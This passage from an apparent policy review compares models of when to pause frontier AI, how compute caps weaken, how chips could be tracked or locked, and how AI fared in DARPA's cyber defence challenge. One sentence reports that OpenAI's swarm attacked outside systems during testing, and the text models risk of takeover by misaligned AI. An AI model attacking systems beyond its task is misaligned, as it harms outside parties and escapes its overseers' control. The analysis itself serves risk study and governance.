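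Even a productivity of 0.57 may not be enough, because a developer that uses all its compute for safety never builds the final model. Gan describes a plan that works from 0.69 upwards, in which the developer puts all its compute into safety research for a year while capability stands still. By then compute has quadrupled, so the developer can repeat the full-speed path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. At a productivity of 0.69, this leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, the risk falls to 2 per cent. In that case, the developer can also keep both promises with a plan that has seven and a half months of learning. Customers then lose 4.1 per cent of the five-year value,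 and the risk is 8 per cent.

The 13 per cent figure understates how hard the first plan would be. Customers receive nothing for 30 months, and the developer makes up the loss only by serving them at full speed afterwards. Gan assumes that the developer's compute keeps doubling throughout, but a real company with no sales for two and a half years could hardly keep buying chips at that rate unless a government paid for them.

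The ceiling alone also provides very little safety. A developer that kept the hazard at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would run a 77 per cent risk of catastrophe. The low risk in Gan's plan comes from the year of research at the start, which keeps the hazard far below the ceiling until the end.

### Early pauses, late pauses and the overhang

Gan calculates the value of a month's pause by multiplying the knowledge gained in that month by all the hazard still ahead, then subtracting the hazard of keeping the current model running. At the start this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117 of cumulative hazard saved. The value falls later because the current model is more dangerous to run and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. From about month 16, a pause does more harm than good.

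The benefit of a pause also depends on how the developer uses its spare compute. If it serves more customers, it learns at half the usual speed, and pausing stops being worthwhile about a month sooner. If it moves the compute from capability research to safety research for the first year, then follows the original development path, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 per cent.

"Early" here means early in the 18 months, when AI can already write all its own software. So the result does not contradict Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 made little sense. His remark that the models of 2026 are a "gold mine" for researchers implies that safety research becomes more productive as models improve, and Gan tests that possibility. If productivity triples over the period, the best time to pause is still the beginning. A long wait, until about month nine, is better only if half of the early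 knowledge also becomes useless for later models. Even then, waiting lowers the remaining risk only from 30 per cent, with an immediate pause, to 27 per cent.

The model also quantifies the worry about compute overhang. If nobody learns anything during a pause but compute keeps growing, the developer resumes with more compute and passes through the most dangerous levels faster than it would have without the pause. If compute stood still too, the pause would only add months of state hazard. In Gan's scenario, a useless 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard while the developer waits and removes 0.201 afterwards. Because of the overhang, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points. The same pause raises that chance if it begins after about month 13.

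This odd result depends on the assumption that step hazard is proportional to speed. If a developer makes an advance in one month instead of two, the hazard per month doubles but lasts half as long, so the total is unchanged. People who fear an overhang believe that hazard rises faster than speed. If it rose with the square of the speed, making the advance in half the time would quadruple the hazard per month and double the total. Gan acknowledges that catching up faster could add risk in that case. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, so his calculation shows only that an overhang need not be harmful.

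### Does safety come from waiting or from progress?

Gan's developer becomes safer by stopping to study, but *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), which considers technology as a whole, argues that societies can also become safer by advancing. If any dangerous technology already exists, a society that stops advancing remains at risk. At Carlsmith's figure of 0.1 per cent a year for disasters other than AI, a thousand years of stagnation would bring *H* to 1, a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe. Faster progress brings protective technologies sooner and makes people richer, and so more willing to pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

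This is weaker evidence against limits on frontier AI than it first appears. In an earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) made the argument about "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up dangerous and protective technologies alike. A limit on the largest training runs would slow one technology. By their reasoning, it would raise risk only if it also slowed much of the work on protective technologies, as it might if vaccine designers and software engineers came to depend on the most capable models.

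In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo model a society that learns about a technology both by using more of it, which is risky because some steps are irreversible, and by waiting, which delays benefits that people want. They prove that an adaptive speed limit, a pace cap that changes as evidence comes in, protects society even though the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or how much risk it is willing to take. It is also the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator would not later want to abandon. The result favours an adaptive limit over a fixed pause or no limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave the question of how fast is too fast, along with monitoring and enforcement, to democratic debate.

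Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch superintelligence if only the people alive today count. Suppose they have 40 years left on average without it, and 1,400 years with it, because it cures ageing. Launching at once then raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 per cent. Launching at once may still be worse than launching later, so he next calculates how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

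| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

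The optimal delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate, because waiting is pointless if research achieves nothing and a short wait is enough if it works very quickly. Suppose the initial risk is 50 per cent and research cuts the remaining risk by 10 per cent a year. The first year of delay removes five percentage points of risk, while about 2.5 per cent of people die during that year. After 9.4 years the risk has fallen to 19 per cent, and another year would remove only about two points, which no longer outweighs the deaths.

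The 2.5 per cent death rate assumes that everyone has the same chance of dying each year and has 40 years left on average. It is more than three times the actual rate of about 0.75 per cent, which Carlsmith uses. With the actual rate, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of about 20 years in the same case, instead of 9.4. Twenty years is an overestimate, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the result suggests that his model overstates the harm of short delays.

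Bostrom also considers a version in which safety research becomes much more productive once the dangerous system exists and researchers can study it. The best policy is then often to develop quickly and pause for some months, or a year or two, before deployment. This seems to conflict with Gan's advice to pause early, mainly because an undeployed system adds no danger in Bostrom's basic version, while Gan counts the hazard of every month a powerful model is running. OpenAI's swarm attacked outside systems during testing, which is a reason to take Gan's assumption seriously.

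The conclusions of these models depend as much on values as on timing. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Bostrom's 97 per cent. If the well-being added by each increase in wealth shrinks quickly enough, even unlimited wealth is worth only a finite amount. A planner with such preferences accepts very little risk of extinction, however fast AI makes the economy grow. The people in Bostrom's model accept much more risk because they gain centuries of life as well as wealth.

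### How productive is safety research?

None of the models establishes how much a month of research improves safety, although nearly all their recommendations depend on it. In Bostrom's table, a developer facing a 50 per cent risk should not wait if research lowers the risk by 1 per cent a year, but should wait 9.4 years if it lowers the risk by 10 per cent a year and 1.7 years if it lowers the risk by 90 per cent a year.

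Gan's productivity figure of 8.3 per cent a month is, as he says, a judgment by the AI Futures Project converted into different units. The Project judged that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 40 per cent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan represented that policy as a 12-month pause at the start, then solved for the productivity that would give 40 per cent. His companion papers, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), use the same figure, so they cannot confirm it.

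The 75 per cent is also a judgment, and a high one. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 per cent by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Using these lower figures leaves his minimum productivity of 0.57 unchanged, but only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the ceiling stayed at 0.0492 and the full-speed risk were 10 per cent, the final model would exceed the ceiling by a factor of about four instead of 57. The minimum productivity would then fall to about 0.2, making the two promises much easier to keep together.

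Experiments can measure how well AI systems perform particular safety research tasks, but nobody has yet worked out how much that performance reduces the hazard. Until someone does, a regulator might prefer rules that help across a wide range of assumptions about how productive safety research is. Gan compares several rules in ten versions of his scenario. A limit on capability research does most good when the time and chips it frees go to safety, and the most dependable rules move compute into safety research early. One of these reserves minimum shares of compute for safety research and for customers, which leaves capability research only 7.7 per cent in his main scenario. When the shares are adjusted to each version, this rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by between 15 and 71 points. Making developers do their research with older models changes the risk by anything from a 36-point fall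 to a 12-point rise, because it slows them mostly near the end, when each extra month is most dangerous. If safety research achieves nothing, even the reserved shares raise the risk by about five points.

### Racing developers

Gan's model represents the rival only as a date, whereas *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can each change their speed at any time, from a standstill to full racing. A safety threshold, much like Carlsmith's "safety range", rises at a constant rate, more slowly than a company racing at full speed. The risk of disaster depends on how far the leading company is above the threshold, and a company that stays exactly at it runs no risk.

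Pausing does not immediately remove the danger created by racing. Suppose the threshold above which a system is dangerous rises at half the speed of a racing company. A company that starts at the threshold and races for a year will be above it by half a year's progress at racing speed. The company must then pause for a year before the threshold catches up, and its system remains dangerous until then.

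In the model, each company's profit is e^(α*A* − β*B*), so it grows with the company's own capability, *A*, and shrinks with its rival's, *B*. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, a one-unit gain in capability multiplies a company's profit by 2.7 and cuts its rival's by about 40 per cent. A disaster ends the game for both, so a company that races keeps the whole gain but bears only part of the loss. Its rival must then either race too or accept lower profits.

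*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a draft thesis by Currie (2026), finds that racing teams may invest less in safety than society would want, but that a team far enough ahead can invest the right amount and still win. Trust between the teams also improves the outcome. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder considers developers who care only about their own survival. They would accept more risk than is good for humanity, so giving them better safety techniques may not always reduce the risk. For example, if a new method made a system half as dangerous, a company could decide to launch it a year earlier. A limit that binds all competing developers would stop them from responding to better safety methods by launching sooner.

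### When both sides invest more

The models so far concern loss of control. For misuse, the main question is whether attackers or defenders gain more when AI makes both of them more capable. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that the answer can change as investment grows. In their simplest case, attackers and defenders search independently for the *N* unknown flaws in a program. If attackers find *A* flaws and defenders find and repair *D*, attackers can expect *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* of theirs to remain usable.

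If a program has ten flaws and attackers and defenders each find one, the attackers can expect to have 1 × 9/10 = 0.9 usable flaws. If each side finds two, they can expect 1.6, and if each finds five, 2.5. Up to this point, better tools for everyone help the attackers, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. After that, the defenders have found most of the flaws and can repair them, so the attackers' expected number falls to 1.6 if each side finds eight and to zero if each finds all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where small armies leave gaps in a defensive line and large ones can fill it. They doubt that the pattern applies to missile defence, the example that Hendrycks and colleagues used to argue against relying on defence.

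A rule that holds back AI tools for everyone could therefore help security if each side would otherwise go from finding two flaws to finding five, but harm it if each side would otherwise go from five to ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that attackers and defenders using highly optimised tools might find more of the same flaws than people searching in their own ways, which would favour defenders. But the simple model leaves out new flaws that appear while the two sides search. If programmers use AI to write software faster than defenders can check it, the defenders may never catch up.

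The formula also assumes that defenders make the effort to use AI, but *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that many companies may not invest in AI for defence. If attackers find eight of the ten flaws and defenders still find only two, the attackers have 8 × 8/10 = 6.4 usable flaws. If defenders get the better tool first and find eight while attackers find two, the attackers have 2 × 2/10 = 0.4. The same improvement in AI leaves attackers with sixteen times as many usable flaws in the first case as in the second. For software flaws, a short delay that applies only to attackers could therefore improve security more than a long one that applies to everyone, provided that defenders use the time to install repairs.

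## Measurements and engineering studies of compute limits

A compute limit reduces danger only if training compute still predicts well what a model can do and someone can detect when a developer breaks the limit. Several measurements bear on the first condition, while the evidence on the second consists mostly of designs, plus a few existing devices.

### Thresholds in current law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report incidents. California counts the compute for later fine-tuning as well as the original training, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with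 yearly revenue above $500 million. All three laws still allow developers to train models above their thresholds, whereas a compute cap would prohibit training above a set amount.

The model with 100 billion parameters described earlier takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below the European threshold. Frontier models take far more. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would do about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in five months, fifty times the European threshold and five times the American one.

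In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide "compute pause button", a set of rules and devices that would stop any training run above a threshold. They prefer compute to tests of what a model can do as the main trigger, because testers find only the dangers they think to look for. Regulators can also count compute before a training run is over. The paper mentions two possible thresholds, 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ operations a second for a computing cluster. These differ greatly in strictness, since a cluster of the second size, working at 40 per cent of its full speed, would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in under three days.

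A threshold can also depend on a company's finances. According to thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require licences only from companies with very large revenue and spending on AI. Such a rule would still cover a rich company that learned to train with less compute, but not a small group that did the same.

### How fast a fixed cap weakens

Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of 2.8 each year. GPT-3's tenfold fall in price works out to a factor of 3.2 a year, but some of that came from cheaper chips.

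*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) reports a faster rate. Puri, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, collected the scores of more than 5,000 open-weight models on six tests of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. The number of parameters a model needed to reach an average score of 35 per cent fell about tenfold in a year. He warns that developers may have tuned their models to do well on such tests. The figure also measures model size, not training compute. Under the rule of six operations per parameter per token, a model with a tenth of the parameters takes just as much compute to train if the developer uses ten times as much data. Puri's result is therefore better evidence of a fall in the compute needed to run capable models than of a fall in the compute needed to train them.

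How long a fixed cap stays effective depends on this rate. Suppose a government caps training at 10²⁶ FLOP, and training a model that could do catastrophic damage currently takes *R* times as much. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, developers can build the dangerous model within the cap after log *R* ÷ log *g* years. The first row below assumes slower progress than any of these estimates, and the last row applies Puri's tenfold figure to training, which probably overstates the rate.

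| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cap lasts, if the dangerous model needs 10 times the cap | Cap lasts, if it needs 100 times the cap | Cap that would be equally strict in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 2.8 times | 2.2 years | 4.4 years | 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years | 10²³ FLOP |

A regulator can keep the cap equally strict by lowering it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest doing so whenever a new model uses less compute to match an older one on a broad set of tests, and they note that the European Commission can already revise its threshold without a vote of the full Parliament. But in the middle row, the cap falls within three years to 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It would then forbid the 100-billion-parameter model, which current European rules allow with no special duties. Each reduction also brings more developers under the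 cap, as Toner warned.

### Gains that need no new training

Users can often get more from a model by letting it work for longer, and a limit on training compute does not prevent this. Suppose the model with 100 billion parameters writes 10,000 tokens each time it tries to find a flaw in a program. One attempt takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so a thousand attempts take 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 80 minutes on one chip. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, and an attacker can test which one it is, the model is useful to the attacker even though it almost always fails.

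In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, give examples of weaker models matching or beating stronger ones by using more compute at run time. A model with only 4 billion parameters performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini by using a method that combines many attempts. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Goemans and colleagues add that run-time compute can replace training compute only within limits.

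The same trend makes chips more important for running a model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, expects open-weight models to become somewhat less important if users have to spend heavily on compute to get the best results. Anyone can still download the parameters, but a criminal with one machine cannot use as much compute to run the model as a company with a data centre. Controls on chips would then limit dangerous use as well as training.

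Giving a model tools also adds to what it can do. Google's Big Sleep connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and Goemans and colleagues describe it as the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. Groups outside the big AI companies have built similar systems at low cost, and once someone publishes the method, others can copy it freely. Secret or specialised data can also improve a model's performance. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which special data sets helped as much as using a thousand times more training compute would.

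Developers can also get around a threshold by distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one. Suppose the model with 100 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens of answers, which takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on those answers takes another 6 × 10²² FLOP. The European threshold is nearly forty times as high as the total. The small model won't match the large one at everything, but it may come close in a narrow field such as finding software flaws.

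All these methods start from an already trained model. Goemans and colleagues observe that elaborate tools can add more to a strong model than to a weak one, so a cap on training also limits what users can build on top of models. They want to keep rules about models but pay more attention to the companies, cloud services and agents that put models to use. A cap does most good if it comes before anyone trains a dangerous model. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that afterwards, authorities would have to restrict who runs the model, and limits on training would matter less.

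### Small models and the open-weight lag

Some harmful uses need so little compute that no threshold could stop them. Puri took historical cases of disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning and faked images, divided each into tasks, and measured how much computing power an AI model would need to do them. Nearly all would run on consumer hardware. Ten old data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars on eBay, would provide more computing power than his highest estimate for any of them. He did not run the campaigns, and the models, all under 30 billion parameters, might not do every task well enough.

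He also measured ordinary work such as predicting protein structures and transcribing customer service calls. Each job needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns, so a government that lowered its compute limits would block this work before it stopped the fraudsters.

For more demanding kinds of misuse, the adaptation buffer depends on how far open-weight models trail the frontier. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026), in which physicists consider which models their field should use, gives the common rule of thumb as six months to a year. This figure comes from the experience of people who use both kinds of model, not from measurement. The physicists also find open-weight models noticeably less useful for theoretical physics, which suggests that the lag is longer for difficult work than for standard tests.

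The lag on hacking could be longer than this, because finding and exploiting a flaw is difficult. It could also be shorter, because an attacker can test whether an exploit works, so extra attempts and good tools help more than they do in physics. The DeepSeek example shows how this could shorten the buffer, since on those tests a user willing to pay for up to two and a half times as many tokens did not have to wait for a better open-weight model.

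The buffer also depends on the attacker's hardware. Suppose a capability appears in an open-weight model with a trillion parameters six to twelve months after it appeared at the frontier. An attacker who can rent or buy a rack of data-centre chips can use it immediately. An attacker with a gaming computer needs a model of perhaps 30 billion parameters, about 33 times smaller. At Puri's tenfold reduction a year, that takes another year and a half, making the whole buffer two to two and a half years. This is consistent with Toner's estimate that AI tasks move from a large cluster to a gaming chip in a couple of years. Hospitals have much less time to prepare for organised criminals and foreign intelligence services, which can get data-centre chips.

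A cap on frontier models prevents the next dangerous capability from appearing, so defenders can deal with existing threats without also facing new ones. It doesn't delay the spread of capabilities that already exist, because open-weight developers below the cap can continue to catch up. To delay that spread, a government would have to restrict the release of open-weight models or the chips available to developers behind the frontier.

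### The chip supply chain

ASML and TSMC, which Carlsmith gave as examples of points of control, play different roles in making AI chips. ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and it gets its mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. TSMC uses these machines to make about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processors. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory closely enough for data to move quickly between them.

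Some of these steps would be better targets for a limit than others. *Measured from the feed* (2026) cites an estimate that four AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used about 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor production. Restricting packaging or memory would therefore affect almost entirely AI, while restricting processor production would also affect the many other products that use the remaining 88 per cent.

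Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that governments could monitor or, if necessary, halt the production of AI chips. They think a factory for frontier chips is currently too large and complex to keep secret. China has tried hardest to build its own supply chain. According to *Building the Pause Button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could make AI chips in 2024 that were about three years behind the best, with many defects. Fithian says China can now build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign parts.

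*The Closing Window* judges that tracking new chip production is considerably easier than finding the chips that companies have already bought, which are spread around the world. It also mentions the speculative danger of a new way to make AI chips without huge factories.

### Checks that could begin soon

The simplest way to track chips is a registry that records who owns each one and where it is. Fithian thinks existing records would help, since a business that buys $10 million of computers reports them to the tax authorities to save money. This is a good reason to expect most private companies to appear in a registry, but a much weaker reason to expect government laboratories or military data centres to appear, because they have no tax bill to reduce and may have orders to stay hidden.

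Timing a chip's replies can also help to prove where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer unless someone has copied the chip's secret key.

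In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) judge that governments could, within about a year, introduce checks on where chips are, who buys them and how the buyers use them. They wrote mainly about American export controls, but say the same checks could help monitor an international agreement. They base this timetable on a feasibility assessment, not a trial.

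Inspectors in a data centre have to determine whether its chips are training a model or only running one. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange updates to the model's parameters. Chips that are only answering customers' questions can work in groups that communicate much less with each other. Article VII of the draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would therefore let inspectors slow the connections between chips until large-scale training became impractical. If the inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

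A reader's comment on *Is a pause enforceable?* objects that a pause which still lets companies run existing models is harder to monitor than one that stops everything. An inspector can confirm that a data centre is switched off much more easily than that it is doing only permitted work. But stopping everything would also shut down hospitals' and banks' AI tools, including the ones they use for defence. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggests a simple rule requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers during a temporary pause within one country. Customers would notice if a company kept much of its compute for itself, and the company would lose revenue from them.

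Inspectors could do much of the checking without new technology. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers) proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with access to the buildings and to employees' messages and work records. They would catch a company that secretly trained a model at a known site, because hundreds of employees would have to keep the project out of their messages. They would not find unknown sites, and their presence would give a rival state the access to technical secrets that worried Carlsmith.

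### Locks on the chips themselves

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "pause button" for AI that would add locks to the hardware. One type of lock would count a chip's operations and stop the chip when it reached a limit. Others would restrict which models a chip can run, or let it exchange data only with a fixed set of other chips, too few for a large training run. The proposal combines these locks with registries, checks on buyers and limits on production, so that anyone trying to evade the restrictions would have to defeat several measures. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the measures are not yet ready for use, particularly those that change the hardware.

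*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes in detail a chip made up of many small blocks that run only with a valid licence. To get a licence, a block generates a long random number, and an authority approves it with a digital signature that only the authority can produce. The block checks the signature against a key built permanently into its circuits. It then generates a new number for the next licence, so nobody can reuse an old one. If each block needed two licences a day, the authority could stop a chip within about half a day by withholding licences from an owner who broke the rules.

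This would give Buterin's soft pause a practical mechanism. The lock is designed for future chips and would not affect those already in use. An earlier proposal put the lock in firmware, the basic software that controls a chip, but owners might be able to defeat it by tampering with the hardware. Even with a perfect lock, someone would still have to decide who should hold the secret signature, since whoever holds it could switch off much of the world's AI.

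### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper that relies on a different change to the hardware. Their "hardwired pause" would end the production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones became available. Fithian and his co-author Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, told Nautilus the pause would last "maybe 10 years". They and the economist Barry Eichengreen wrote in Mint that it could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

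The plan to make chips that run models but can't train them relies on a difference between the two processes. To run a model, a chip calculates from the question to the answer. To train one, it must also keep the intermediate results, work backwards through them to find how each parameter should change, and store the new values. A designer can leave out much of the hardware these extra steps need. The most restrictive version builds the parameters of one approved model into the circuits, where nobody can change them.

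Such chips already exist on a small scale. In *AI baked into silicon*, the newsletter writer falkai describes the HC1, which Taalas built with 24 engineers and $30 million. It runs a single model and uses a tenth of the power of an ordinary AI chip. To make a chip for another model, Taalas changes only two of about a hundred metal layers, which takes around two months. Falkai recommends the chip for wearable devices, a much smaller role than replacing the data centres that run frontier models. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue that a pause would improve the market for such chips, because the model built into a chip is currently soon replaced by a new one.

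Other specialised chips are less restrictive. *Exstill* (2026) proposes a chip with circuits that fit one model architecture, the general plan of the calculation, but owners can load new parameters whenever they like. The chip could therefore run an unapproved model of the same architecture that was trained elsewhere. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are more specialised than Nvidia's general chips but can both train and run models. A treaty would therefore need an exact definition of "inference-only".

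Inference-only chips that can load new parameters could also help train better models. Ord distinguishes run-time compute that serves customers from run-time compute that developers use in training. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, a model attempts many problems, and a separate step then adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that succeeded. Inference-only chips could run the attempts, while a much smaller number of old training chips could adjust the parameters. A chip with fixed parameters prevents this because it cannot load the improved model. However, its owner would also have to replace the chip to correct a dangerous fault in the model.

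The pause would have to begin with existing chips still in place, because making enough inference-only replacements takes time. Fithian says that inspectors would need to register "the vast majority" of existing chips and verify that they were not being used for training, with tools that are still in development. Even a small gap in the register could matter. If the world had five million training-capable chips, a register that listed 98 per cent of them would miss 100,000, about as many as OpenAI used for Astra. An evader would still have to bring these chips together or connect them over long distances. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts each with cooling, they would draw 150 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Fithian adds that China has less AI hardware in total than OpenAI.

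### Ten years of better algorithms

Cheating on the hardwired pause would be hard in the first years because frontier training runs are so large, but it would get easier as training methods improve. Training a model as capable as Astra in five months would take 100,000 chips today, and the table shows how many of the same chips it would take in later years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
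|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 46,000 | 27,000 | 7,300 |
| 2 times | 12,500 | 3,100 | 98 |
| 2.8 times | 4,400 | 550 | 3 |

A model that takes ten times as much compute as Astra would need ten times as many chips, or about 30 after ten years in the last row, which would fit in a cupboard. At that scale, people might also use gaming chips, which the phase-out would probably leave alone. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, counts the minimal effect on consumer hardware as an advantage of monitoring only large facilities. After enough progress in algorithms, leaving consumer hardware alone would become a gap in the plan. Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "breakdown point" for the size at which a training run becomes too small for a policy to police.

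So the ten-year claim depends on the pause greatly slowing research on algorithms. If inspectors could reliably find any group of 1,000 chips, efficiency would have to improve by less than about 1.6 times a year for an Astra-sized run to remain detectable after a decade. This is possible, because researchers test many new methods with large experiments, which a pause would prevent, and the past rate comes from years of fast-growing compute and investment. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that a lasting halt must cover algorithms and data as well as compute, so that progress in one doesn't undo limits on another. But to check for forbidden ideas, inspectors would have to read people's research notes, which they don't need to do to count chips.

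The plan's "scientific preserves" make this harder. In these internationally governed centres, researchers could still use training-capable chips for declared, transparent work. Carlsmith's worry about leaked methods applies even more there, because the work would be open.

Even a pause of only three to five years could be valuable, since the first year of safety research brought the largest benefits in Gan's model. The hardwired pause would also reduce a problem that Gan analyses in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In his main example, an agreement between two countries can hold for only 18.9 months, because compute keeps growing during the pause and a country that cheated could catch up faster and faster. That growth would end if factories stopped making training-capable chips, but better algorithms would still shorten the time available to respond.

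The working paper studies only the case in which the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other has paused. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part, but that damaging cyberattacks could change it quickly. Fithian expects that if either country openly refused, other countries could slow it by withholding machines and parts, but could not easily force it to stop. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, the Australian Institute of International Affairs objects to pauses in general on the grounds that knowledge cannot be recalled once it has spread, and doubts that anyone can verify a rival's capabilities. The hardwired pause partly avoids the second objection because inspectors would count chips and check their use without having to judge a secret model's capabilities.

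A pause would also protect the companies that lead when it begins. If only approved models could run on new chips, the developers of those models would face no new competitors for years. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday acknowledge that these developers could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them. Hospitals and software companies would then have to buy their defensive AI from those few developers and could not expect a better model soon.

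## Controlled tests of AI in attack and defence

Hospitals that depend on a few developers for defensive AI need to know how well it works, and whether the same models would help their attackers more. Researchers have tested AI in both roles, choosing the target, the tools and the time allowed, which lets them compare models and count successes. But these tests leave out much of what decides a real attack, including opponents who react and fixes that nobody installs.

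### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the largest test of AI as a defender. Forty-two teams entered its AI Cyber Challenge, and seven reached the final in August 2025. The organisers chose open-source programs that critical infrastructure and health care depend on and planted 63 flaws in them, mostly modelled on real past flaws. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), teams could not interact with their systems after deploying them, and the organisers checked the patches by hand afterwards. The final lasted about 143 hours. A system scored points for an input that triggered a flaw, which proved the flaw was real, and more points for a patch that removed it without breaking the program.

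DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86 per cent) and repaired 43 (68 per cent). In the semi-final a year earlier, the systems there found 37 per cent and repaired 25 per cent. In the final, the systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches, while *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) counted 25 flaws and 12 patches.

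Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula shows what such results could mean for security. Suppose attackers with equally good tools find 54 of the 63 flaws and defenders repair 43. If the two sides search independently, attackers can expect 54 × 20/63, or about 17, of their flaws to remain usable. If both sides run the same tools and find the same 54 flaws, 11 remain usable. If the defenders never run the tools, all 54 remain usable.

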